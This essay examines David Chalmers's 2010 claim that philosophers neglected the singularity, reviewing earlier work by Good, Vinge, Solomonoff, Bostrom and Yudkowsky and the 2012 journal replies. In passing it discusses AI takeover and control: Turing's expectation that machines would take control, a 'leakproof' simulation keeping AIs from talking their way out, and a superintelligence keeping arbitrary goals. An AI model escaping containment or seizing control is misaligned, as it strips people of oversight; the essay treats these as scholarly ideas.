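# David Chalmers's claim that philosophers had neglected the singularity

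## What Chalmers said in 2009 and 2010

David Chalmers is an Australian philosopher of mind who named the "hard problem of consciousness", the problem of explaining why brain activity comes with any experience at all. In 2009 he directed the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University. In 2010 he published a long article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on the singularity, the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway growth of intelligence. Early in the article he remarked that academics, including philosophers, had mostly not taken an interest in the idea. Others often retell this remark in a stronger form.

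The article grew out of a talk at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on science, technology and the future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) founded the conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. In 2009 the institute, a nonprofit outside the universities, was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It brought that year's Summit to New York on 3 and 4 October. Its president, Michael Vassar, said in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) that the programme would now include "deeper philosophical issues of consciousness such as mind uploading", which means transferring a human mind onto a computer. Apart from Chalmers, the organisers billed only two speakers as philosophers: Gary Drescher, also an AI researcher,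 and Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing whom they also listed as a philosopher of science.

Chalmers recalled in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he began thinking about the idea in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. It felt like his own invention, though he thought others had probably influenced him, and he had certainly come across *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1996 he argued for the possibility on the Australian television programme *Lateline*, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat. He first met the word "singularity" a year later, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to work at the Singularity Institute. He mentions no philosophy seminar or philosophy journal in this account. One person's memories are weak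 evidence about a whole discipline, but these fit what he later wrote about philosophy.

### Three senses of the word

*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers 2010) starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than humans can, that machine could design one better still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

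Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion", an argument he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves machines running on the latest hardware. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total time is

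2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each generation of machines is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, which also passes every finite bound before the four years are up. Chalmers acknowledges that the infinite version is physically impossible, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits. The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

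Chalmers distinguishes three uses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means technological change so rapid that nobody can predict where it leads. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence must go to infinity, as in the sum above. In what he calls the core sense, it means the intelligence explosion Good described, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, whether or not speed also explodes. He says he will always use the word in this sense.

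That definition narrows what could count as evidence for or against his remark about academics. Under it, a philosopher who had written about accelerating technology would not have written about the singularity. The definition also fits poorly with the views of the people who popularized the term. Chalmers credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with the term, and Vinge and Kurzweil with popularizing it. But he also recommends a taxonomy by Yudkowsky that places Kurzweil in an "accelerating change" school and Vinge in an "event horizon" school, with Good as the main representative of the intelligence explosion school.

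### The argument, premise by premise

Chalmers uses three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument then runs, in slightly compressed form:

1. AI will arrive before long, absent defeaters.
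2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, "soon after" to mean within decades, and "before too long" to mean the total of these waits. He intended these figures to be cautious. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from hardware, because he thought the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said human-level AI within three decades, so before about 2040, would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half".

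A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, or a decision by humans or machines that a singularity is a bad idea. Chalmers deliberately avoids defining a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because his conclusion would then mean only that there will be a singularity unless there isn't. He admits that it is still not always clear what counts as a defeater. A shortage of resources, for example, might stop systems from using their capacity, or it might mean they never had it.

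Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation: the brain is a machine, we will be able to simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior, and a system that behaves that way counts as AI. He also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second premise, he argues that if people build AI by a method they can keep improving, a better version of that method should yield AI+. For the third, he appeals to a "proportionality thesis", which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He set the argument out this way so that an opponent would have to say which premise is false.

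The objections that Chalmers discusses under the first premise show he knew that philosophers had argued about thinking machines for half a century. John Lucas argued in 1961 from Gödel's theorem that no machine can match a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that any computer could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block held that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers answers Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus by noting that an AI need not be a conventional computer. He sets Searle and Block aside by measuring intelligence purely through behaviour, since a system whose outputs are superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it has a mind. If philosophers had neglected something, it was the later steps, from human-level machines to far more intelligent ones, and the consequences for everyone else.

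### What listeners reported in 2009

Chalmers called his New York talk "Simulation and the Singularity". The fullest account is *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009), which David Wood wrote the morning after attending. According to Wood, Chalmers explained Good's argument and the AI, AI+ and AI++ labels, then compared four ways of getting there. Direct programming was "really hard", learning was "still hard", and brain emulation was "not extendible", meaning that a copied brain gives no obvious way to reach something better. Simulated evolution was "where my money is". (By 2012, at least for the first premise, he gave evolution a secondary role behind emulation.) He wanted the evolution to happen in a "leakproof" simulated world, so that its inhabitants would learn nothing about ours and could not talk their way out. He ended with uploading, as a way for humans to join the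 superintelligences.

Wood records no complaint about philosophers or academics. Neither does Popular Science's reporter in *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), who concentrated on the simulated world and on Chalmers's proposal to replace a person's neurons one at a time while the person stays awake. An attendee noted the formal argument and a time scale of centuries in the blog post *David Chalmers* (2009). The New Atlantis's correspondent (2009), who covered the whole event, rated the talk by far the best of the first day because it went straight to the question of whether a singularity will happen. Kurzweil closed that day by answering several of Chalmers's points, and the dispute recorded on the same correspondent's live blog is about brain emulation and how to build AI. Chalmers soon gave the talk again at the City University of New York. The philosopher Richard Brown, who heard it there,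 wrote in *The Singularity and Simulation* that he hoped it would start people talking. That remark, which is Brown's and not Chalmers's, suggests that Brown did not think they were talking already.

The closest match to the claim is in *Singularity Summit 2009* (Khan 2009), where the science writer Razib Khan reports that Chalmers "admitted he was an outsider" and played around with the assumptions of the singularity's enthusiasts. That admission was about his own standing at the summit and was not a judgement on his profession.

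Chalmers may still have made the claim at the 2009 Summit. People who blog about a conference tend to write down ideas like the leakproof worlds and leave out brief opening remarks. The Summit's video of the talk, which The New Atlantis linked to on 10 November 2009, is the place to check. But the claim first appears in the written record in 2010, so that record doesn't support quoting it as something Chalmers told the Summit.

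The passage on academic neglect first appears in the draft that Chalmers put online in the spring of 2010, almost word for word as the journal later printed it. In his announcement, which a sceptical blogger reproduced in *David Chalmers – The Singularity* (2010), he called the paper "a written version of the talk" and said he was "still an amateur on these topics". He revised the surrounding paragraphs before publication. In the draft he traced the term "singularity" to an article that Vinge published in 1993, and in print he moved the date back to 1983. Meanwhile he had presented the material to audiences from West Point to Delhi, including a lecture at Oxford in May that Nick Bostrom's research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, helped to organise. Hofstadter and several AI researchers had sent comments. He kept the passage after it had been widely exposed to people who knew the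 earlier literature.

### The wording

Directly after setting out the three senses of "singularity", Chalmers writes that one might expect the subject to be of great interest to academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but that in practice "this has not been the case". He says that Good was highly regarded in the universities, yet Good's 1965 article was "largely unappreciated at the time". Later discussion, he says, "has largely taken place in nonacademic circles", such as internet forums, popular media and books, and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suggests that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" may explain the academic resistance to it, which he considers "a shame".

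Chalmers makes this claim about three groups, of which philosophers are only one. He says the same of AI researchers, whose subject this most obviously was. His claim is also fairly modest. He says the singularity had not been of *great* interest to these people, so a few of them may have had some interest, and he uses "largely" twice in the next two sentences.

Chalmers's use of the word "resistance" is the weak point, because people can't resist an idea they have never heard of, though they can neglect it. He moves from neglect to resistance within a few lines and gives no example of an academic who encountered the idea and dismissed it as too speculative. He also offers no count of papers or survey of journals. His explanation is a guess, as his "perhaps" indicates, and his observation of neglect is an impression he formed as a well-placed newcomer to the subject.

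Retellings tend to omit Chalmers's footnotes. Note 6 is attached to the sentence that denies academic interest, and it begins "With some exceptions". Chalmers cites work by four academics: Bostrom (1998 and 2003), the economist Robin Hanson (2008), Hofstadter (2005) and Moravec (1988 and 1998). He adds that Hofstadter organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and that Bostrom's institute had organised activities more recently. He writes that the discussions "include" these, so he did not mean the list to be complete. Of the four, only Bostrom is a philosopher by profession. In note 7, two pages later, Chalmers says that others had discussed the article's main themes "many times before", especially outside universities.

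Chalmers himself names Good and Vinge in the body of his text and Moravec and Bostrom in the note, so he had not overlooked these four possible counterexamples to his claim.

### Three readings

Chalmers cannot have meant that no philosopher had discussed the singularity before him, because he cites Bostrom. Critics find this strongest reading of his claim the easiest to answer, because it is the only one that a single counterexample would refute.

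A second reading is that philosophers as a body had paid the idea little attention and that most of the discussion was happening elsewhere. The wording supports this reading, which explains "great interest", "largely" and the exceptions in the note. It also fits one of the aims Chalmers gives in note 7, to bring the themes to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He repeated that aim in the 2012 reply, describing an audience of academics "who may well have much to contribute", which would be an odd thing to say of people who had been contributing all along.

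The third reading is that philosophers and others may have discussed the singularity, but few did so rigorously. Chalmers does not say this in the neglect passage. He comes closer a page or so later in the introduction, where he hopes to reason about speculative outcomes "with at least a modicum of rigour" and says that he wants to explore and perhaps strengthen the foundations of the idea. He did not openly compare his rigour with that of earlier work until 2012, when he said that earlier discussions had often taken place in non-academic forums "and often in non-rigorous ways", and that he had wanted a "somewhat clearer and more rigorous" footing than previously published work had provided.

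Later retellings can merge these statements or broaden them. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov interviewed Chalmers in March 2012, and his summary in *Philosopher David Chalmers* (Danaylov, 2012) lists as one of the topics that academia, and philosophy in particular, does not seem to engage with technology. That complaint is much broader than the one in the article, and a philosopher of technology could fairly object to it without disputing anything Chalmers wrote about the intelligence explosion.

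The second and third readings also need different evidence. Finding the works and checking who wrote them would show whether few philosophers had written on the singularity. The complaint about rigour is harder to settle, because "previously published work" includes the academic exceptions as well as the websites, and a bibliography doesn't show how well the people on it argued.

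## Who had written on the subject before 2009

Few works on the intelligence explosion appeared before 2009, so this section discusses them author by author. Good's famous argument takes up only three sentences of his 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and the abstract is mostly about the brain. Good believed that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without a better understanding of human thought. He therefore developed a "subassembly theory" of how brains store memories and meanings, which he adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons act together. The article came out in *Advances in Computers*, where few philosophers are likely to have seen it.

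Good had the idea earlier and kept returning to it. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, Muehlhauser (2012) found the argument in a 1959 paper, where Good already expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one, ending in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the subject, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In 1982 he remarked that the problems of philosophy were nowhere near solved after 2,500 years, and suggested that people might be able to build the machine first and ask it to solve them.

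Chalmers remarked that the 1965 article was "largely unappreciated at the time", which fits with the fact that Good was still asking for somebody to start the discussion in 1970. But Good did have some readers. Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that human survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is very nearly a sentence of Good's reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. A fair test of Chalmers's remark would be to count citations from the article's first ten or fifteen years. A total count would mix readers from around 1970 with the many who came after the passage was famous. Gizmodo has since published an excerpt from a book whose author calls Good's argument "rarely left out" of discussions of AI and the singularity.

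Vinge's 1983 article was an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. In his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage quoted in *Singularity*, an entry in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, he predicts intelligences greater than our own and a future as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He dwells there on the problem that nobody can write realistic science fiction about such a future, and does not describe a chain of machines designing better machines.

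Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) added the chain of successively greater intelligences. He expected a greater-than-human intelligence to speed up all progress, including the creation of "still more intelligent entities" in still less time. He quoted Good at length, including a condition that Chalmers's quotation omits. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not faced the worst of this, since such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Vinge signed the paper from a university mathematics department and wrote it for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, though people usually describe him as a novelist.

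Harvard University Press published Moravec's *Mind Children* in 1988, and Oxford University Press published its successor, on robots, in 1998. In the passage from *Mind Children* that Muehlhauser reproduces, Moravec concedes that intelligent machines threaten human existence. He thinks we have "very little choice" about building them, because only a bigger and more capable culture could survive the virus or asteroid that will come sooner or later.

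### Solomonoff's equations and Yudkowsky's sum

Two of these writers did some mathematics. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed milestones on the way to machines far more capable than the whole community of computer scientists. He called a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement "a critical point". He then modelled what would happen once machines could do computer science. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on machines, scaled so that *R* = 1 would buy, at the starting price, the equivalent of the entire human community each year. Then

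d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The first equation says that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. The second says that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff set *A* at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2.

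In exponential growth, the rate is proportional to *c*, and *c* stays finite at every date. Here the rate depends on *c*², so for any positive *R* the community becomes infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff guessed that in about forty years ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make *R* = 0.1, and the community would become infinite about 11 years later. He wrote that "Infinity is a bit high" and settled on an estimate of hundredfold growth over those 11 years.

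Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the speed explosion, but in Solomonoff's equations the number of researchers goes to infinity. Chalmers partly acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says that Solomonoff also discusses a "population explosion".

The four-year sum comes from an essay that Yudkowsky put on his website in 1996. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed after *n* doublings. After the tenth doubling, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years remains.

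That November, Yudkowsky also used the argument on the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum for technology optimists. Hanson had objected there that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that even smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* Yudkowsky answered that extra intelligence was unnecessary, because "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. (Moore's law is the regular doubling of computer power.) Hanson (1996) replied under the same heading that computer power is not intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had given too little reason to think computer power would keep doubling every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the machines experience them.

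A small change to the sum shows how much depends on Hanson's second point. Suppose that each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the one before. The total time is then

2 + *k* + *k*²/2 + *k*³/4 + … = 4/(2 − *k*) years, if *k* is less than 2.

With *k* = 1 the total is four years, as in Yudkowsky's essay, and with *k* = 1.5 it is eight. At *k* = 2 the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. Above 2, progress slows down. Yudkowsky's essay contains no argument about the value of *k*. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked the essay "obsolete" and stopped endorsing both its forecast of a singularity by 2021 and the argument from hardware trends.

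### Bostrom and the 1998 discussion

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". He argued that machines would probably reach this level in the first third of the twenty-first century. Most of his case is about hardware. He estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, about 100 signals a second across each synapse, and perhaps 5 bits per signal. Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ from the retina. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so at the usual rate of doubling, machines would pass Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom also discussed how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, which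 is the step that matters for Chalmers's argument. The paper appeared in a journal of futures studies and was reprinted in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* in 2006. His 2003 paper, in a conference volume on cybernetics, discussed the ethics of building such machines.

In a 1998 online debate, Bostrom did something closer to what Chalmers would later do. Hanson says in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge because ordinary conversations about the idea seldom stayed on it long enough to examine it. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and the Extropians list then debated the matter for two weeks. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Bostrom distinguished three claims that people combined under the word "singularity": Verticality (extremely fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He thought the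 definition should not include Unpredictability, because if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody has a reason to try to steer it. He also denied that a sufficiently intelligent machine would drop its original goals for worthier ones. It might, for example, want to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible.

These comments are conceptual analysis by a trained philosopher, written 12 years before Chalmers distinguished his own three senses of "singularity". They were contributed to a web page and a mailing list, the kind of "nonacademic circles" where Chalmers said the discussion was happening. They first appeared in a book when *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted them.

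The same debate offers some support for Chalmers's later remark about rigour. In *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson wrote that most people would grant that such a transformation could happen over a billion years, but complained that Vinge had offered no analysis for his radical claim that it would take only a few years. Vinge had told Bostrom that very fast progress was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, arguing mostly by analogy with the past. Chalmers tries to supply an argument for such rapid progress with his proportionality thesis.

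### Which works count against the claim

The remaining two academic exceptions in Chalmers's note are by Hofstadter and Hanson. Hofstadter's 2005 paper is a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on adaptation in natural and artificial systems. Chalmers cites it for its scepticism about extrapolating from hardware and about forecasts measured in decades. Hanson's 2008 article, in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, treats the singularity as a question about economic growth.

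The last three columns of the table correspond to the three readings of Chalmers's claim: that no philosopher had written on the subject, that few had, and that little of the writing was rigorous. "Yes" means the work counts against that reading.

| Work | Author's profession | Venue | Do machines design better machines? | Against "no philosopher" | Against "few philosophers" | Against "little rigour" |
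|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Statistician | Academic series on computing | Yes | No | No | A little |
| Vinge, 1983 | Mathematician and novelist | Popular magazine | Not in the passage on the singularity | No | No | No |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | AI researcher | Management journal | Yes, by making computing cheaper | No | No | Yes |
| Moravec, 1988 and 1998 | Roboticist | University-press books | Yes, in the 1988 book | No | No | A little |
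| Vinge, 1993 | Mathematician and novelist | NASA symposium, then a magazine | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Independent writer | Website | Yes | No | No | A little |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Philosopher | Futures journal, later a philosophy journal | Discusses the step beyond human-level AI | Yes | A little | Yes, on hardware |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Philosopher | Conference volume | Yes | Yes | A little | A little |
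| Hofstadter, 2005 | Cognitive scientist | Academic book chapter | Discussed with scepticism about dates | No | No | A little |
| Hanson, 2008 | Economist | Engineering magazine | Mainly about economic growth | No | No | A little |

A roboticist's book is evidence of interest among philosophers only if philosophers reviewed it, taught it or argued with it. The same goes for the work of Good and Vinge, however well known they became. Bostrom's two papers are different because he is a philosopher. They refute the claim that no philosopher had written about superintelligence, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that few had, because he wrote both.

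The work of non-philosophers is evidence against Chalmers's claim that AI researchers also neglected the singularity. Besides Solomonoff and Moravec, his references include Jürgen Schmidhuber on self-improving problem solvers (2003), Steve Omohundro on self-improving AI (2007) and Shane Legg's doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence (2008), but his note of exceptions includes none of these three. AI researchers seem to have neglected the subject less completely than philosophers did, though these are still few authors for so large a field.

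### Can machines think, and what if they improve themselves?

Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle, Block and others had long disputed whether machines can think. Their dispute isn't evidence against Chalmers's claim, because someone can take any position on that question without addressing what happens when machines start designing their successors.

In 1950 Alan Turing asked in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal, whether machines can think, and philosophers have been answering him ever since. Muehlhauser leaves that paper out of his timeline because it concerns only the possibility of AI. But he quotes a 1951 piece in which Turing said that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Philosophers paid much less attention to this prediction than to the question of whether machines can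 think.

Vinge noticed the same imbalance in 1993. He wrote that most of the controversy about AI was over whether people could create human equivalence in a machine, and he thought that if they could, there was "little doubt" that more intelligent beings would soon follow. He took the objections of Penrose and Searle seriously as reasons why the singularity might never come. The older debate therefore bears on the newer one, but only on its first step, which is whether a machine can match human intelligence.

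The places of publication also differ. Lucas published in *Philosophy*, Block in the *Philosophical Review* and Searle in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, where specialists would see their arguments and answer them. None of the works in the table first appeared in a philosophy journal. The closest case is the 2006 reprint of Bostrom's paper.

### Philosophers Chalmers left out

Muehlhauser names 18 authors for the years up to 1993, and only one of them, Laszlo Versenyi, seems to have been a professional philosopher. Versenyi published "Can robots be moral?" in 1974. Muehlhauser calls his list incomplete, and he was looking for ideas about catastrophe, but he had research assistants and good reason to want distinguished forerunners. For 1997 he also lists Bostrom's "Predictions from Philosophy? How philosophers could make themselves useful". The title suggests that Bostrom thought philosophers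 were not yet making themselves useful in this way. Chalmers's references include neither paper, and nothing by Max More, another participant in the 1998 debate, who had a doctorate in philosophy but worked outside the universities.

John Leslie and Aaron Sloman are also missing from the references. Leslie, a philosopher, wrote *The End of the World* (1996), about how the human race might die out. Sloman moved from philosophy into AI research and published *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* in 1978. Each would count against the neglect claim to the extent that he discussed machines that improve themselves. General work on extinction, or on what philosophers can learn from computing, belongs to a neighbouring subject. Chalmers cites some philosophers on such subjects, including Luciano Floridi on the morality of artificial agents and Colin Allen on teaching robots right from wrong, and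 he did not count them as exceptions either.

Even if Leslie, Sloman, More and Versenyi all count in full, they and Bostrom make five philosophers in about 35 years, very few compared with the number who have written on whether machines can think. To overturn the second reading, someone would have to find a body of work that Chalmers and Muehlhauser both missed.

A publication record can't show interest that never reached print. Philosophers may have taught Good's argument in seminars or talked about it over lunch. Chalmers himself had been interested in the idea for well over a decade by 2008, but anyone searching the philosophy journals that year would have counted him among the philosophers who took no interest. Muehlhauser says that people on the Extropians list, in hundreds of discussions, first proposed ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public, and that subscribers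 had agreed to keep the early years private. The record also can't show why philosophers didn't publish. A philosopher who had never heard of the intelligence explosion and one who thought it too silly to answer would both have published nothing, so a shortage of papers is no evidence for the "resistance" that Chalmers suspected.

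## How commentators and critics replied

Chalmers suspected that academics resisted the singularity because it sounded too speculative. At least one philosopher had reacted that way before the article existed. Massimo Pigliucci, a biologist turned philosopher, heard Chalmers's talk at the City University of New York in 2009 and attacked it on his blog the next day. He thought Chalmers had read too much science fiction and that such talks bring philosophy into disrepute.

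Pigliucci complained that Chalmers extrapolated from the growth of computing power, which is a poor guide unless we understand what produces intelligence. He also said that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no positive reason for any premise. He thought the phrase "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless it turns out not to be. Chalmers answered much of this in the article that followed. He defined the three terms, argued for each premise, expressed distrust of forecasts based on hardware, and restricted what can count as a defeater. Pigliucci's doubt about whether anyone can measure intelligence well enough to tell AI from AI+ is harder to dismiss. Chalmers told him that the argument needed only some quantity, "G", linked to a set of cognitive capacities, but conceded that the idea needed more work.

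Pigliucci did not mention anyone who had written on the subject earlier, so his post has no bearing on whether philosophers had neglected it. It does provide an example that Chalmers's article lacks, of an academic dismissing the idea for its speculative flavour. But one blog post from 2009 can't explain any neglect over the previous four decades. Pigliucci also said he was glad to see philosophers taking a serious interest in science and in debates about future technology, though he thought this was a bad example.

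### The symposium of 2012

The longer replies appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers gave the talk again as a plenary lecture at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. Awret (2012) recalls in his *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed at the closing party that the talk would suit a special issue. Awret became the guest editor and planned to ask philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, biologists and others for commentaries, which Chalmers would then answer. The journal also accepted submissions, and the result filled two double issues in 2012.

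Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, lists 13 commentaries in the first issue. They range from four pages by the psychologist Susan Blackmore to 44 by the philosopher Barry Dainton. In the introduction, Awret promises one more, by Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, but that paper came out in the second issue.

In his reply, Chalmers counts 26 contributions. Their 28 authors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. Among the other 11 were a neuroscientist, a physicist, a psychiatrist and two writers. Chalmers sorts the papers by attitude. About four held that a singularity is likely, and about 11 more leaned that way or at least discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven wholeheartedly so. His sorting leaves out one paper, by the philosopher Richard Brown, on whether simulated beings would be conscious.

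Because Chalmers names the authors in each group, the two tallies can be combined. This table counts people, not papers.

| Attitude, as Chalmers judged it | Philosophers | AI researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A singularity is likely | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Sympathetic | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mildly sceptical | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wholeheartedly sceptical | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Not classified | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 11 |

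Chalmers's categories are rough. He puts the AI researcher Marcus Hutter among those who think a singularity likely. But in *Hutter on Singularity*, a review of the first issue, Hanson reports that Hutter wasn't sure anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to just thinking faster.

None of this measures how interested philosophers were in general, since an editor who looks for nine philosophers will probably find them even if most of the profession has barely heard of the subject. Awret says that the two issues include more than 20 solicited commentaries, but he doesn't say how many people he asked or how many declined. Two other well-known philosophers of mind, Ned Block and Paul Churchland, had reportedly agreed to write, but neither is among the 28. They may have lost interest or missed the deadline. Some contributors were also already involved. Chalmers (2010)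 thanks Hutter, Shulman and the AI researcher Drew McDermott for comments on the target article, and Bostrom and Hanson are two of the four exceptions in his note.

The topics the nine philosophers chose are a little more informative. By Chalmers's count, 12 of the 26 papers are mainly about whether there will be a singularity or AI at all. Only three of the nine, Bostrom, Selmer Bringsjord and Jesse Prinz, contributed to those. Brown and Daniel Dennett wrote about consciousness, Dainton, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider about personal identity, and Eric Steinhart about links with theology. So six of the nine responded to an article on the intelligence explosion by writing mainly about older philosophical subjects. They had some reason to, since the last third of the article is about uploading and the journal is about consciousness. Still, this is roughly what one would expect if few philosophers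 had worked on the explosion itself.

Chalmers thought that the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on his proportionality thesis, which supports the step from AI+ to AI++. He called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator focused on it, though a few came close. According to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design. McDermott objected that if each generation's gain is exponentially smaller than the last, intelligence approaches a limit. With gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the total never exceeds 2. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each generation must surpass the one before by at least a fixed amount δ. After *n* generations the total gain is then at least *n*δ, which eventually passes any limit. Neither his definitions nor McDermott's arithmetic settles whether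 real machines would keep making gains of that size, which is the question the proportionality thesis is supposed to answer.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a better test of Good's argument, suggesting that what is true of designing machines may also be true of teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher" could teach teachers better than any existing teacher can, those teachers could teach better ones still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. He doubted that this would happen. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains have limits. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to explain why designing machines is different.

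### Was there anything new in the article?

Awret is the only contributor known to have endorsed the neglect claim outright. He writes that science fiction writers had always liked the idea and that mathematicians, AI researchers and futurists had discussed it, but "until recently, the subject has not been as popular with philosophers". He reprints Chalmers's passage on academic interest but moves the exceptions to a note of his own, where he calls the situation "academic neglect", a blunter phrase than any in the passage.

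Awret also goes further than Chalmers by calling him the first to give a "detailed comprehensive philosophical analysis" of the singularity. That may well be true, since Bostrom's 1998 comments were much shorter. But Awret was introducing a special issue he had helped conceive, and he offers no survey of the literature, so his agreement is an informed impression, like Chalmers's own claim.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, titled his commentary "Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!" He said that Vinge had already covered nearly everything in Chalmers's article, and he cited a self-improving program of his own from 1987. Readers discussed the first issue on the forum LessWrong, under lukeprog's (2012) post *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*. One quoted Schmidhuber's statement that progress towards self-improving AI is "already substantially beyond what many futurists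 and philosophers are aware of".

This objection has some force against the article's originality, but it mostly supports the claim of neglect. Vinge's priority doesn't show that philosophers had discussed the singularity, and if they need to catch up, they have not been paying attention. The 1987 program counts only slightly against the part of the claim about AI researchers, because a person can write a program that improves itself without asking what would happen if such programs became far more intelligent than people.

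Chalmers did not dispute Schmidhuber's point about priority. He replied to Schmidhuber's other contention, that AI research was close to producing a singularity and that philosophers should stop discussing it so abstractly. Schmidhuber's main evidence was the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Chalmers noted that the working versions lagged far behind the theory, and he advised caution about bold claims from researchers promoting their own frameworks. He did not discuss Schmidhuber's other evidence, that his group's neural networks had recently won competitions in recognising traffic signs and handwriting.

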